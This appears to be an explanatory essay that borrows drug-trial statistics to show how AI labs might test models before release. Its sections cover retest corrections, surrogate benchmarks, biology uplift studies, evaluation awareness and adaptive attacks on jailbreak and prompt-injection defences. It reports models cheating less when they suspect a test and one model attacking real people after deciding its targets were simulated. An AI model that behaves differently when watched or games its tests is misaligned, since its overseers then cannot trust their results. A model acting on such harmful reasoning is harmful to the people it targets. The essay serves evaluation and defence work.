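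For trials with interim analyses, the FDA asks for a success criterion at each decision point. A company can use a sceptical prior, which gives little probability to very large benefits, so that a lucky early result has less influence. It can also use a prior to bring in older data. The main trial of Rebyota, approved in 2022 for recurrent gut infections, formally included results from the phase 2 trial.

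An AI lab might want to borrow evidence from a model's safe predecessor in the same way. This would be risky when the new model is more capable, because the prior would pull the estimate towards the behaviour of a weaker system. The agency asks companies to simulate conflicts between the old and new data and to plan for them. Its draft was open for comment for 60 days and is not binding. Regulators elsewhere may be more cautious, since a footnote to E20 describes its section on Bayesian methods as "not fully harmonized".

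### The rotavirus trial

Vaccine makers faced an unusually hard version of this problem after 1999. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea and is the leading cause of death from stomach infections in young children. In 1998 American authorities licensed a vaccine called RotaShield and recommended it for all infants. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) explains that trials before licensing had found no link with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. Monitoring after the vaccine went on sale then found about one extra case for every 10,000 vaccinated infants. The maker, Wyeth, withdrew RotaShield in October 1999.

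At that time Merck was already testing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq. Natural rotavirus infection did not appear to cause intussusception, and early data suggested that the two vaccines differed biologically, so Merck had some reason to hope RotaTeq was safe. But the company needed a trial that could detect a very rare harm without exposing many infants to it. The FDA's outside advisers unanimously approved the trial's design and its criteria for success in May 2000, and the trial began in January 2001.

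The trial, called REST, randomly assigned infants to the vaccine or a placebo at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. Infants got their first dose at 6 to 12 weeks old, before the natural rate of intussusception rises, so that extra cases would stand out. Staff contacted the families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose. They lost track of fewer than 0.1% of the infants, which was important because a handful of cases would decide the result.

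The vaccine had to meet two criteria:

- At no point could the split of cases between vaccine and placebo cross a boundary that signalled harm. There was one boundary for the 42 days after any dose and another for the first 7 days, when most of the RotaShield cases had occurred.
- At the end, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be 10 or lower.

Merck planned to enrol 60,000 infants and then check the second criterion. If the vaccine did not meet it, the company would add 10,000 infants at a time, up to 100,000. The vaccine missed the criterion at 60,000, so Merck enrolled another group and the trial ended with about 70,000. A trial of fixed size would have needed about 85,000.

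Heyse and colleagues expected only about eight cases among 60,000 infants if the vaccine was harmless, and with so few cases any interval is wide. With eight cases, the upper end of the interval would fall below 10 only if no more than four were in vaccinated infants, so their measured risk could be no higher than the placebo group's. The limit of 10 was therefore stricter than it looks beside the 1.3 that the FDA later set for diabetes drugs.

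Even so, the second criterion alone would have given weak protection. By the planners' figures, about 1.4 infants in 10,000 would develop intussusception during follow-up without any vaccine. A risk ratio of 10 would mean about 13 extra cases per 10,000, far more than RotaShield caused. The planners therefore had to rely on the harm boundaries for much of the protection.

#### Why nobody corrected the harm boundary

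After each confirmed case, an independent board learned whether the infant had received the vaccine. It plotted the running total and could recommend stopping the trial if the lower end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio rose above 1. For the 42-day boundary, this required at least six cases if all were in vaccinated infants. It would also have been met if, for example, 8 of 9 cases or 10 of 12 were in vaccinated infants. Three cases in the first week after vaccination would have been enough if the placebo group had had none in 42 days.

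The board reviewed the data after every case, so it had many chances to be misled by luck. A statistician would normally tighten the boundary to compensate, but Merck deliberately did not. A tighter boundary would have required a more lopsided split before the board could act, and more infants might have been harmed in the meantime. The main drawback of Merck's choice was a higher chance of abandoning a safe vaccine. Merck did adjust the final estimate of risk for the repeated reviews, because an error there could have put a dangerous vaccine on the market.

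The planners simulated 10,000 trials for each level of risk to see how the rules would work together. A harmless vaccine crossed a harm boundary 6% of the time and met both criteria the other 94%. When the risk ratio was 6 or more, the trial almost always stopped early. When the simulated vaccine had RotaShield's pattern of risk, the trial stopped 85% or 91% of the time, depending on which of two government studies supplied the figures. Even a trial this large could therefore miss a vaccine as risky as RotaShield.

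REST found a similar risk of intussusception in both groups. Regulators still asked for studies after licensing, including one with about 44,000 infants and another with about 90,000. Later surveillance of far more infants found a small excess with the new vaccine too, very roughly 1 to 5 cases per 100,000 infants. That would have meant at most one or two extra cases among the 35,000 infants who received the vaccine in REST, too few to notice. Health authorities have kept recommending the vaccine because it prevents far more illness than it causes.

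### What carries over to a model

A lab can copy most of REST's discipline by freezing a release candidate (the model's weights, system prompt, classifiers and surrounding software) and running the deciding tests only on that version. Otherwise the lab is testing something that customers never receive. Anthropic's biological tests of Mythos 5.1 had a mild form of this weakness, since some used a version from earlier in training.

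Before the first deciding test, the lab can also write down how many retests it will allow and what standard each must meet. This prevents it from deciding after a bad result that one more attempt is reasonable. The people who hold the deciding tests should also be separate from those training the model or waiting to announce it.

REST's treatment of benefit and harm suits AI models particularly well. A lab should apply a correction for every attempt to show that the model is safe enough, because each attempt is another chance of a false pass. It should count any sign of danger without a correction, even one from an early checkpoint or an informal experiment. The lab will then investigate some false alarms, which is practical because rerunning a test on a model takes hours or days, while a vaccine trial takes years.

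#### A patched model is a new product

Merck's vaccine didn't change during REST, so every infant's data could be used to answer the same question. When a lab patches a model, the earlier results describe a version it has replaced. Pocock's boundaries and alpha spending formulas assume that all the data are about one treatment, so the lab can't simply add the patched model's results to the old one's and has to start the count again.

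The patch may also break something that worked, because training a model to refuse one kind of request can change how it responds to others. The lab therefore needs to rerun the full set of tests, not just the one the model failed. A closer equivalent in drug regulation is a change to the manufacturing process for a biological medicine. The maker must show that the product is comparable before and after the change, and may have to run new clinical studies if laboratory tests cannot show this. A few patches need less retesting. If a lab makes a classifier stricter and changes nothing else, the classifier will still block every request it blocked before, so the old failure count remains an upper limit for the same test requests.

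Even if each patched model is treated as a new product, the case for testing it more strictly after its predecessors failed depends on how often patches work. The FDA does not demand more of a drug because the company's previous drug was useless, but for both drugs and models, the share of passes that are mistakes depends on how many candidates are good. If half of patches work, correcting for earlier failures hardly matters. If only 1 in 20 works, a test that passes 90% of properly fixed models and 2.5% of the rest will be wrong in about 35% of its passes. Tightening the test so that only 0.5% of unfixed models pass cuts this to about 11%, but the test then passes only about 75% of fixed models.

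Successive versions of a model share nearly all their training, and three failed patches give some reason to doubt a fourth. Testing these versions is therefore more like testing one drug repeatedly than testing a series of unrelated drugs. A lab with good evidence that a patch removed the cause of a failure could argue for a looser correction for repeated testing, but it should make that argument before it sees the new score.

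### Training against the test

The most direct way to spoil a test is to train on it. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 prompts and finds 15 failures, a rate of 1.5%. It then trains the model on those 15 prompts until it handles them all correctly. If the training also fixes half of the similar failures that the test missed, the true rate is now about 0.75%. But the model passes every prompt in the old test, so the rule of three would wrongly put the rate below 0.3%. A fresh set of 1,000 prompts would show about seven or eight failures.

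OpenAI retried old jailbreaks before it released GPT-6 Astra. Repeating known attacks is a good way to check that earlier fixes still work, but it gives little information about how many other vulnerabilities remain.

A lab can also overfit to a test without training on its prompts. If 20 checkpoints all fail on exactly 1.5% of requests, and each is tested on its own random 1,000 prompts, the best of them will typically show about eight failures, or 0.8%, by luck. A lab that releases this checkpoint and reports its score understates the risk by almost half. The gap can grow if the engineers keep adjusting the training recipe to improve the same score, because they gradually learn which changes raise the score on that particular test.

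Labs usually guard against this by keeping two pools of prompts. Engineers can use the development pool as often as they like, but its results count as evidence of danger, not of safety. The lab keeps the other pool sealed and uses each set of prompts in it for only one deciding test. If the model fails, the lab gives the engineers that set so they can see what went wrong, moves it to the development pool, and uses a new sealed set for the next attempt.

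Testers can reuse a sealed set of prompts only if the engineers learn nothing except that the model failed. After four failures in a row, the engineers know only that the model needs another patch, so the prompts cannot have shaped the fifth version. If each unsafe version has at most a 0.5% chance of passing, the chance that any of five unsafe versions passes is at most 2.5%. This saves prompts, but the engineers have to patch the model without knowing what went wrong. If they learn even which category of request caused a failure, they can start to tailor the model to the test.

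New test sets can also leak if a prompt closely resembles one in the development pool or appeared on the internet before the model's training data were collected. Someone independent of the training team should check for both before the first deciding test.

### A retest plan with numbers

Suppose a company will release a model only if it gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of a defined class of dangerous requests. The company accepts a 2.5% chance of a false pass and wants up to five attempts. The 1% limit keeps the arithmetic easy. A real limit for help with a pathogen would be far lower and would need a much larger test.

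Before the first attempt, the company collects 10,000 independent prompts and divides them at random into five sealed sets of 2,000. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time would fail about 20 prompts in each set. If the company planned a single attempt, it could allow up to 11 failures, because such a model has a 2.1% chance of doing that well. Over five attempts, however, the same rule gives a false pass about 10% of the time. The company therefore allows at most nine failures per attempt, which lowers the chance of a false pass to about 0.48% each time and 2.4% over all five.

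| True failure rate | Passes one attempt, 11 failures allowed | Passes one attempt, 9 failures allowed | Passes within five attempts, 9 failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 0.48% | 2.4% |
| 0.5% | 70% | 46% | 95% |
| 0.3% | 98% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The last column shows the results if the patches change nothing, which is the worst case for a dangerous model. The correction has little effect on a model well below the limit. A model at 0.5% will often need a second or third attempt, but the company could make an earlier pass more likely by using larger test sets.

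For signs of harm, the company checks the count after every 500 prompts and makes no correction for the repeated checks. It stops as soon as there is good evidence that the true rate is above 1%, which means 11 failures in the first 500 prompts, 18 in 1,000, 24 in 1,500 or 30 in 2,000. REST's uncorrected boundary stopped 6% of harmless vaccines because a harmless vaccine had a risk ratio of exactly 1, the level the boundary was testing. Here a good model is well below the limit, and one that fails 0.3% of the time has less than a one in a million chance of triggering a stop. The company therefore gets the extra protection with almost no added risk of stopping a good model.

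| Result of an attempt | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 9 failures or fewer in 2,000 | The model passes this test |
| 10 to 29 failures in 2,000 | The company studies the failures, patches the model, freezes it and tries again on a new sealed set |
| Any stopping point reached | The company may not simply patch and retry; it must find the cause and explain to an independent reviewer why the next version should be different |
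| Five attempts without a pass | The company withholds the model, or proposes a restricted release with its own limit and its own tests |

Each retest also includes all the other safety tests. If the release depends on several of them, such as tests with separate limits for biology and cybersecurity, the company doesn't need a further correction as long as the same frozen version must pass them all. It would need one if it could choose its best result from several versions.

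The company should publish the number of attempts along with the final score. A result of nine failures in 2,000 looks the same in a system card whether it came on the first attempt or the fifth, but by the fifth the model has had four earlier chances to pass by luck. A company could also defeat the plan by starting a new series of five attempts whenever it renames the model, so the count should restart only after a substantially new training run.

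## Checking that test results predict behaviour in use

Large samples and strict retest rules make a test result precise, but the company also has to know whether the result predicts what will happen after release. Heart specialists found in the late 1980s that a measurement can be a poor guide to what happens to patients.

### The drugs that calmed the heart

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. Researchers use surrogates because they give results sooner. A drug can lower blood pressure within weeks, while a trial that counts strokes takes years. Some surrogates predict that outcome well, as blood counts did for the leukaemia drug imatinib.

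Extra heartbeats, which are common after a heart attack, looked like another good surrogate because they can turn into a fatal rhythm and patients who have more of them are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed them, including flecainide. The review *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that early safety data had linked the drug to dangerous rhythms, and that the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing the extra beats prevented sudden death.

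The trial enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, and the main comparison was among patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. The surrogate had therefore already improved before these patients were randomly assigned to continue the drug or switch to a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports a 2.5-fold increase in deaths (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped both drugs early and later stopped a trial of a third drug for the same reason.

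Better heart monitoring would not have helped, because the monitors already recorded heartbeats accurately. An earlier, smaller trial shows how easily researchers can overlook the deaths. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that 9 of 48 patients given lorcainide died within six weeks, against 1 of 47 on placebo. Among the patients who could still be measured in the sixth week, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe rhythm problems, against 13 of 34 on placebo. The researchers called lorcainide "an effective anti-arrhythmic agent". It was effective on the surrogate measure, rhythm problems, but that comparison left out everyone who had died.

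### A benchmark score as a surrogate

A model's score on virology questions is a proxy for the chance that somebody will use the model to cause an outbreak. To cause one, the person must ask the right questions, notice when an answer is wrong, do the physical work and avoid being caught. A model may answer far more questions correctly without making the hardest of these steps easier, in which case the score overstates the danger. The model may also help in ways the questions don't test.

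Drug researchers check a surrogate measure by running trials that record both the surrogate and the real outcome. Nobody can run such a trial for biological attacks, so the nearest substitute is a human uplift study, in which people attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty with or without a model.

### Whether models help novices

Early studies of this kind were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory studies from 2025, with 8 and 10 participants. Two much larger studies came out in February 2026, and their results seem to conflict.

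*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted a set of hands-on tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people with models and five without completed the core tasks.

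Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for some problems. They randomly assigned 47 of the novices to work with or without models, and the other ten alternated between the two. Model access multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

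| Study | Participants | Measure | Result with models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, main result | 153 | Completing the core laboratory tasks | 0.79 times the success rate | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues, pooled estimate | 153 | Success at a typical laboratory task | 1.42 times the success rate | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Correct answers on computer-based tasks | 4.16 times the odds | 2.63 to 6.87 |

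The laboratory trial found no significant benefit, but so few participants finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. The pooled estimate uses more of the data, though Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after the trial. They also found that people with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

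Whether these results cross a threshold depends on how the company wrote it. Anthropic's analysis for Opus 4 treated a 2.8-fold improvement in written plans as the most that would keep the risk acceptable. If a company applied the same figure to laboratory work, the mid-2025 models would just pass, since the upper ends of both intervals are 2.62. They would fail under the FDA's stricter margin of 1.8. For the computer tasks, an odds ratio of 4.16 from a 5% baseline means about 3.6 times as many correct answers, with an interval from roughly 2.4 to 5.3, so the same models would fail at 2.8. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, likewise suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. A threshold that mentions only "meaningful help to novices" lets the company choose whichever study suits it.

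Neither study could verify a threshold based on absolute risk. In the invented example earlier, the threshold allowed a model to raise each group's chance of getting past the laboratory work by at most 0.2 percentage points. By a rough calculation, the data from the laboratory trial are compatible with an increase of up to 6 points, thirty times that limit. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 points either side would take more than 100,000 people in each arm of the trial. A company with such a threshold would have to rely mainly on its risk model and use the trial only to catch large errors in it.

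#### How long a result lasts

The laboratory result also describes models that people have stopped using. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined participants' conversations and notebooks, looking at a planning step that needed no manual skill. It found that only 29 people in the model group had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked, compared with 56 in the original coding. Twelve succeeded at the bench, as many as 41% of those with a sound plan, so poor manual skill looks like a smaller obstacle than it did under the original coding. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants without a sound plan.

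This is a good reason not to use a reassuring trial of one generation of models as evidence for releasing the next. It does not show that a repeat of the trial would find a large effect, because people who started with a bad plan might have failed later anyway.

A company can't run an eight-week trial for every release candidate. Reflection, an AI developer, ran a smaller one before releasing its Beam model, comparing plans novices wrote with Beam to plans they wrote with an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the study was not statistically significant and involved no laboratory work. It might be more useful for a company to run one large trial per generation and test the same models on its benchmarks. It would then learn how much real help corresponds to a given benchmark score, and would have some basis for interpreting the scores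 of models developed between trials.

### When testers get too little out of a model

Even a well-chosen test gives too low a score if the testers use the model badly. In the computer-based study, models working alone often scored higher than the novices who were using them (0.492 against 0.253 on one set of questions, and 0.605 against 0.422 on another). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the novices were not using the models to their full ability. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model, and those who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers checked this.

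Pre-release tests can understate the risk of releasing a model if somebody later uses it more skilfully than the testers did. Signs of such weak elicitation include a second team getting a much higher score from the same model, or a score that is still rising as the testers allow more attempts, more computing time or better tools. Testers can also find signs in the transcripts. For example, if the model refused a fifth of the questions and the testers marked those as wrong, the score partly measures the model's safeguards rather than its ability.

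The remedies mostly require more effort from testers. They can use a version of the model without refusal training, give it the tools an attacker would have, try several phrasings of each question, and train it briefly on worked examples of similar tasks. They should continue until further effort stops raising the score. A human trial should include some participants who are good at using models, because Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

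### Questions the model has seen before

If test questions and their answers were in a model's training data, the model may remember the answers without being able to solve similar problems. This contamination raises scores on tests of dangerous ability, which usually leads to a false block, but it also makes the model look safer on tests of good behaviour, which can lead to a false pass. OpenAI replaced one of its exploit benchmarks because of contamination. People can find the answers too. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants came across test questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one question set early.

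The clearest sign that a model saw test questions during training is a higher score on published questions than on unpublished ones. Suppose a model gets 70% of 200 published questions right and 55% of 200 unpublished ones. The gap is 15 points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 24, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the unpublished questions might be harder. To check, testers can give both sets to an older model whose training ended before the published set came out. If the older model does equally well on both, the newer one has probably seen the published questions. The company should then base its release decision on the unpublished set and write a new set for the next model.

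### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A test is saturated when every new model scores near the top, so further improvement has almost no effect on the score. The Frontier Model Forum advises choosing benchmarks that still separate weaker models from stronger ones and replacing them when they stop doing so. The laboratory trial's main measure had the opposite problem, because so few people completed all the core tasks, with or without a model, that it could show little difference between the groups. A small pilot with a weak model and a strong one can reveal either problem, because a useful test should give them clearly different scores.

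Harder questions are one replacement, but tests closer to the real task are often better. OpenAI built a benchmark of 100 everyday laboratory problems from raw data because the tidy images in published papers may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary results (*Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*). Anthropic has turned to measures with no maximum score, though these still need a pass mark. Graders estimated that the work experts did with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, would have taken them 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model had not reached Anthropic's next biology threshold but asks what higher number would have done so.

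### When the model recognises the test

Unlike the faults described so far, evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it may be under test) has no rough equivalent in medicine, because a drug has the same chemistry in a trial as in ordinary use.

Drug trials do guard against what people know. In a blinded trial, neither patients nor their doctors can tell who is taking the drug, because hope and disappointment affect how patients feel and how doctors judge them. But the patients all know they are in a trial. Blinding hides which treatment they got, whereas a model's testers would need to hide the trial itself, and from the thing they are testing. (A closer parallel is the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution until it was over. Researchers exposed them by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.)

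Blinding in the older sense still matters for human uplift studies, where it is only partly possible. Hong and colleagues did not tell the people judging the results which group each participant was in, but participants knew whether they had a model. Zhang and colleagues point out that there is no placebo for a language model. Reflection went a little further. Everyone in its trial had a model, so it could use an alias to hide which one.

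Recent models very often suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. The problem affects more than one company. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the same research, describes Google's Gemini 4 Argon writing in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

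A model could consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it and behave no differently. The 96% figure therefore doesn't measure how wrong a company's test results are. To measure that, testers have to change what the model believes and compare its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line describing it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and used an obvious trap chosen because it was likely to show a difference, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. But it suggests that a model's belief that it is being tested can change its behaviour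 a lot, and that this effect can appear from one version to the next.

Anthropic's audit found signs inside the model that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a release decision requires knowing the size of the effect.

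A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 5% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the testers will measure

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 5% ≈ 1.2%.

If it suspects one in only 10% of real tasks, the rate in use will be

0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 5% = 4.6%,

about four times as high. A larger test would measure the 1.2% more precisely. The testers could look only at the 4% of runs without any suspicion, but they would need 25 times as many runs, and a model may have suspicions that it does not write down.

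#### Tests built from real use

A better approach is to make the test hard to tell from real work. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with a new model, it classified them as tests about as often as models classify ordinary use as a test. By contrast, GPT-5.2 classified OpenAI's older tests as tests more than 99% of the time, according to Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils deployment simulation to predict AI risks*. Replaying conversations also gave better forecasts. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating*, a shorter account of the work. A set of deliberately difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

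The difficult prompts are still necessary, because ordinary conversations contain few serious attempts to do harm. The method also works less well for agents, whose behaviour depends on files, websites and other programs that testers have to simulate. It requires private conversations, which OpenAI acknowledges outside evaluators generally cannot get. These evaluators are best placed to check a company's results independently, but they have to use the tests that models most easily recognise as tests.

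Bad behaviour counts against a model even when it suspects a test, and deserves much more weight than good behaviour under the same suspicion. This holds even if the model thought nobody would be hurt, because it can be wrong about that. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In reconstructions, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

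### Working out a safety margin

After reducing each fault as far as they can, testers can allow for the remaining error by setting the pass mark below the threshold. Similarly, to choose the first dose for human volunteers, drug developers take the highest dose that did no harm in animals, convert it to a human equivalent, and normally divide by at least ten.

Suppose a company decides that a model is dangerous if a skilled user could get it to complete 60% of a set of tasks. Its testers are probably less skilled than the best users, so they will get a lower score. To estimate the gap, the company can compare its pre-release scores for older models with the best scores anyone later got from them. The gap is easier to express in odds, the ratio of successes to failures, because adding a fixed number of percentage points could push a score past 100%.

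A score of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. If skilled users typically double the odds, a model at the threshold would have odds of 0.75 in the company's own test, a score of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. The company must also allow for chance. With 400 independent tasks, the upper end of the 95% interval stays below 43% only if the model completes at most 152 tasks, or 38%.

| How much skilled users multiply the odds | Score in the company's test for a model at the threshold | Highest score that passes, out of 400 |
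|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gap) | 60% | 220 (55%) |
| 2 | 43% | 152 (38%) |
| 3 | 33% | 115 (29%) |
| 5 | 23% | 76 (19%) |

The gap matters much more here than chance does. More tasks would recover at most about five points, while assuming a gap of 3 instead of 2 would lose nine. The middle rows are plausible, since in the two comparisons from Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone had about 2.9 and 2.1 times the odds of the novices using them. That gap was between novices and models, though, and the gap between professional testers and determined attackers could be smaller or larger.

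A wide margin also blocks some safe models. If the company assumes a gap of 3 but its testers have found everything the model can do, a model that scores 40% will fail despite being well short of the threshold. The company can justify a narrower margin by showing that, on older models, outsiders seldom beat its testers by much. It has to fix both the margin and the threshold before the test.

The same method could in principle cover evaluation awareness. If peralice's result holds, a company would take Fable 5.2's rate of cheating in tests it recognises as tests and multiply it by about five. But that ratio comes from a single task, and it was close to one for the previous version. Until testers can measure the effect more reliably on each new model, a company has no sound basis for choosing the multiplier, and a margin based on a guess could be far too small.

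## Testing safeguards against attackers who adapt

People who attack a model's safeguards deliberately look for failures, unlike patients who react badly to a drug. They try the requests most likely to work, watch what the model refuses, change their approach and tell others what succeeded. A safety margin fixed before release cannot fully account for this behavior.

### Many attempts, one success

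If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 0.001, this gives the 63% chance over 1,000 attempts mentioned earlier. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts and a 98% chance in 400. The chance rises only because the attacker makes more attempts, so a success rate means little unless the testers also report the number of attempts.

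Attackers can also choose what to send, so their chance of success can vary widely even when the tester's average success rate is accurate. Suppose there are ten ways to word a dangerous request. Nine never work and the tenth works 1% of the time, so a tester who uses all ten equally measures a success rate of 0.1%. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 1,000 times has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. Spreading the 1,000 attempts evenly over the ten wordings raises that chance to 63%, and an attacker who works out which wording works and sends only that one is almost certain to succeed.

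Real attempts differ this much. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through the screen. Without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance, about 98% of attackers would have succeeded by the 20th try, but only 78.6% had succeeded by the 200th (57.1% with safeguards). Attacks succeeded quickly on some targets and hardly at all on others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by fitting a curve to the spread of success rates, then using it to predict the results of many more attempts. This is better than assuming a single rate, but it still assumes that the attacker keeps doing the same thing.

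Attempts depart most from independence when attackers share methods. Suppose 1,000 people each make one attempt with a 0.1% chance of success. On average, one of them succeeds. If that person posts a method that works 90% of the time, about 900 of the next 1,000 people to use it will succeed on their first try. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a similar jump. The model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests, but on up to 99.4% of requests that included the same short piece of text. Methods can also work on later models. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor.

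Some jailbreaks are less reliable than this. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a jailbreak as successful only if it works on all *k* repeats, and finds that success rates fall as *k* rises. A method that worked once for its inventor may fail for the next person who tries it.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Developers often test a safeguard against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how far such results can be trusted by attacking 12 published defences with methods that adjust to each defence's responses. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user.

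The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two defences that rely on instructions to the model, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive attacks more than 95%. On GPT-5 Mini, however, the adaptive attack succeeded 47% of the time against one of these two defences and 69% against the other.

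Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with cash prizes and more than 500 participants. In the 29 scenarios that allowed a comparison with their automated search, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. In several of the contest's challenges, fewer than 1% of the submitted attacks worked. Because a public release exposes the model to everyone's attempts, the collective success rate of 100% is a closer guide than the percentage of attacks that worked, which would make the defence look strong to a company.

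These attackers had ample computing power and sometimes knew exactly how the defence worked, because the study tested whether each defence could be broken at all. Successful searches took a median of only 13 to 110 queries, depending on the defence and the model. But most of the defences were single research tools, while a company can combine several safeguards with account bans and regular repairs, so the study is stronger evidence against testing with fixed lists than against every safeguard now in use.

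*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, late 2026) found much the same for agents that browse the web. Its attacking program had up to ten rounds against each defence and succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both against agents that see only the screen and against agents that also read the page's code. That average overstates how cleanly the study replicates the earlier result, because most of the defences had already failed against the fixed attack. The fixed attack succeeded about 90% of the time with no defence, so adaptation could add little. Adaptation had its clearest effect on a detector called SnapGuard, where it raised attackers' success against agents that read the code from 15.9% to 80.6%.

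Some defences resist adaptive attacks better. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap on a small open model, averaged over several defences. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), an adaptive attack did no better than the standard one against Progent, a defence outside the model that restricts what the agent may do. However, on two of the task sets, the agent under attack completed only about half as much of its work with Progent as without it.

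| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, on MetaSecAlign 70B | 1% | 99% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Spotlighting, on GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | Nasr and colleagues |
| SnapGuard, agent that reads the page's code | 15.9% | 80.6% | Zhang, Zhong and colleagues |
| Average of several defences, on Qwen3-4B | 21.7% | 41.8% | *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks* |
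| Progent | 4.2% | 2.6% | *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* |

A low success rate for adaptive attacks is weak evidence that a safeguard works if the attacker was weak. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that an automated attacker failed in all 900 of its queries to Claude Sonnet 5. The attacker used GPT-4.1-mini, a much weaker model than Sonnet 5, to write its attacks, so the result may reflect the attacker's limits as much as Sonnet 5's robustness.

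### Defenders adapt too

Developers can reply that this evidence is one-sided because most of these studies let the attacker adapt to a fixed defence. A company that runs its own model can monitor for attacks, ban accounts and fix weaknesses. Attackers also need time and money, and many will give up.

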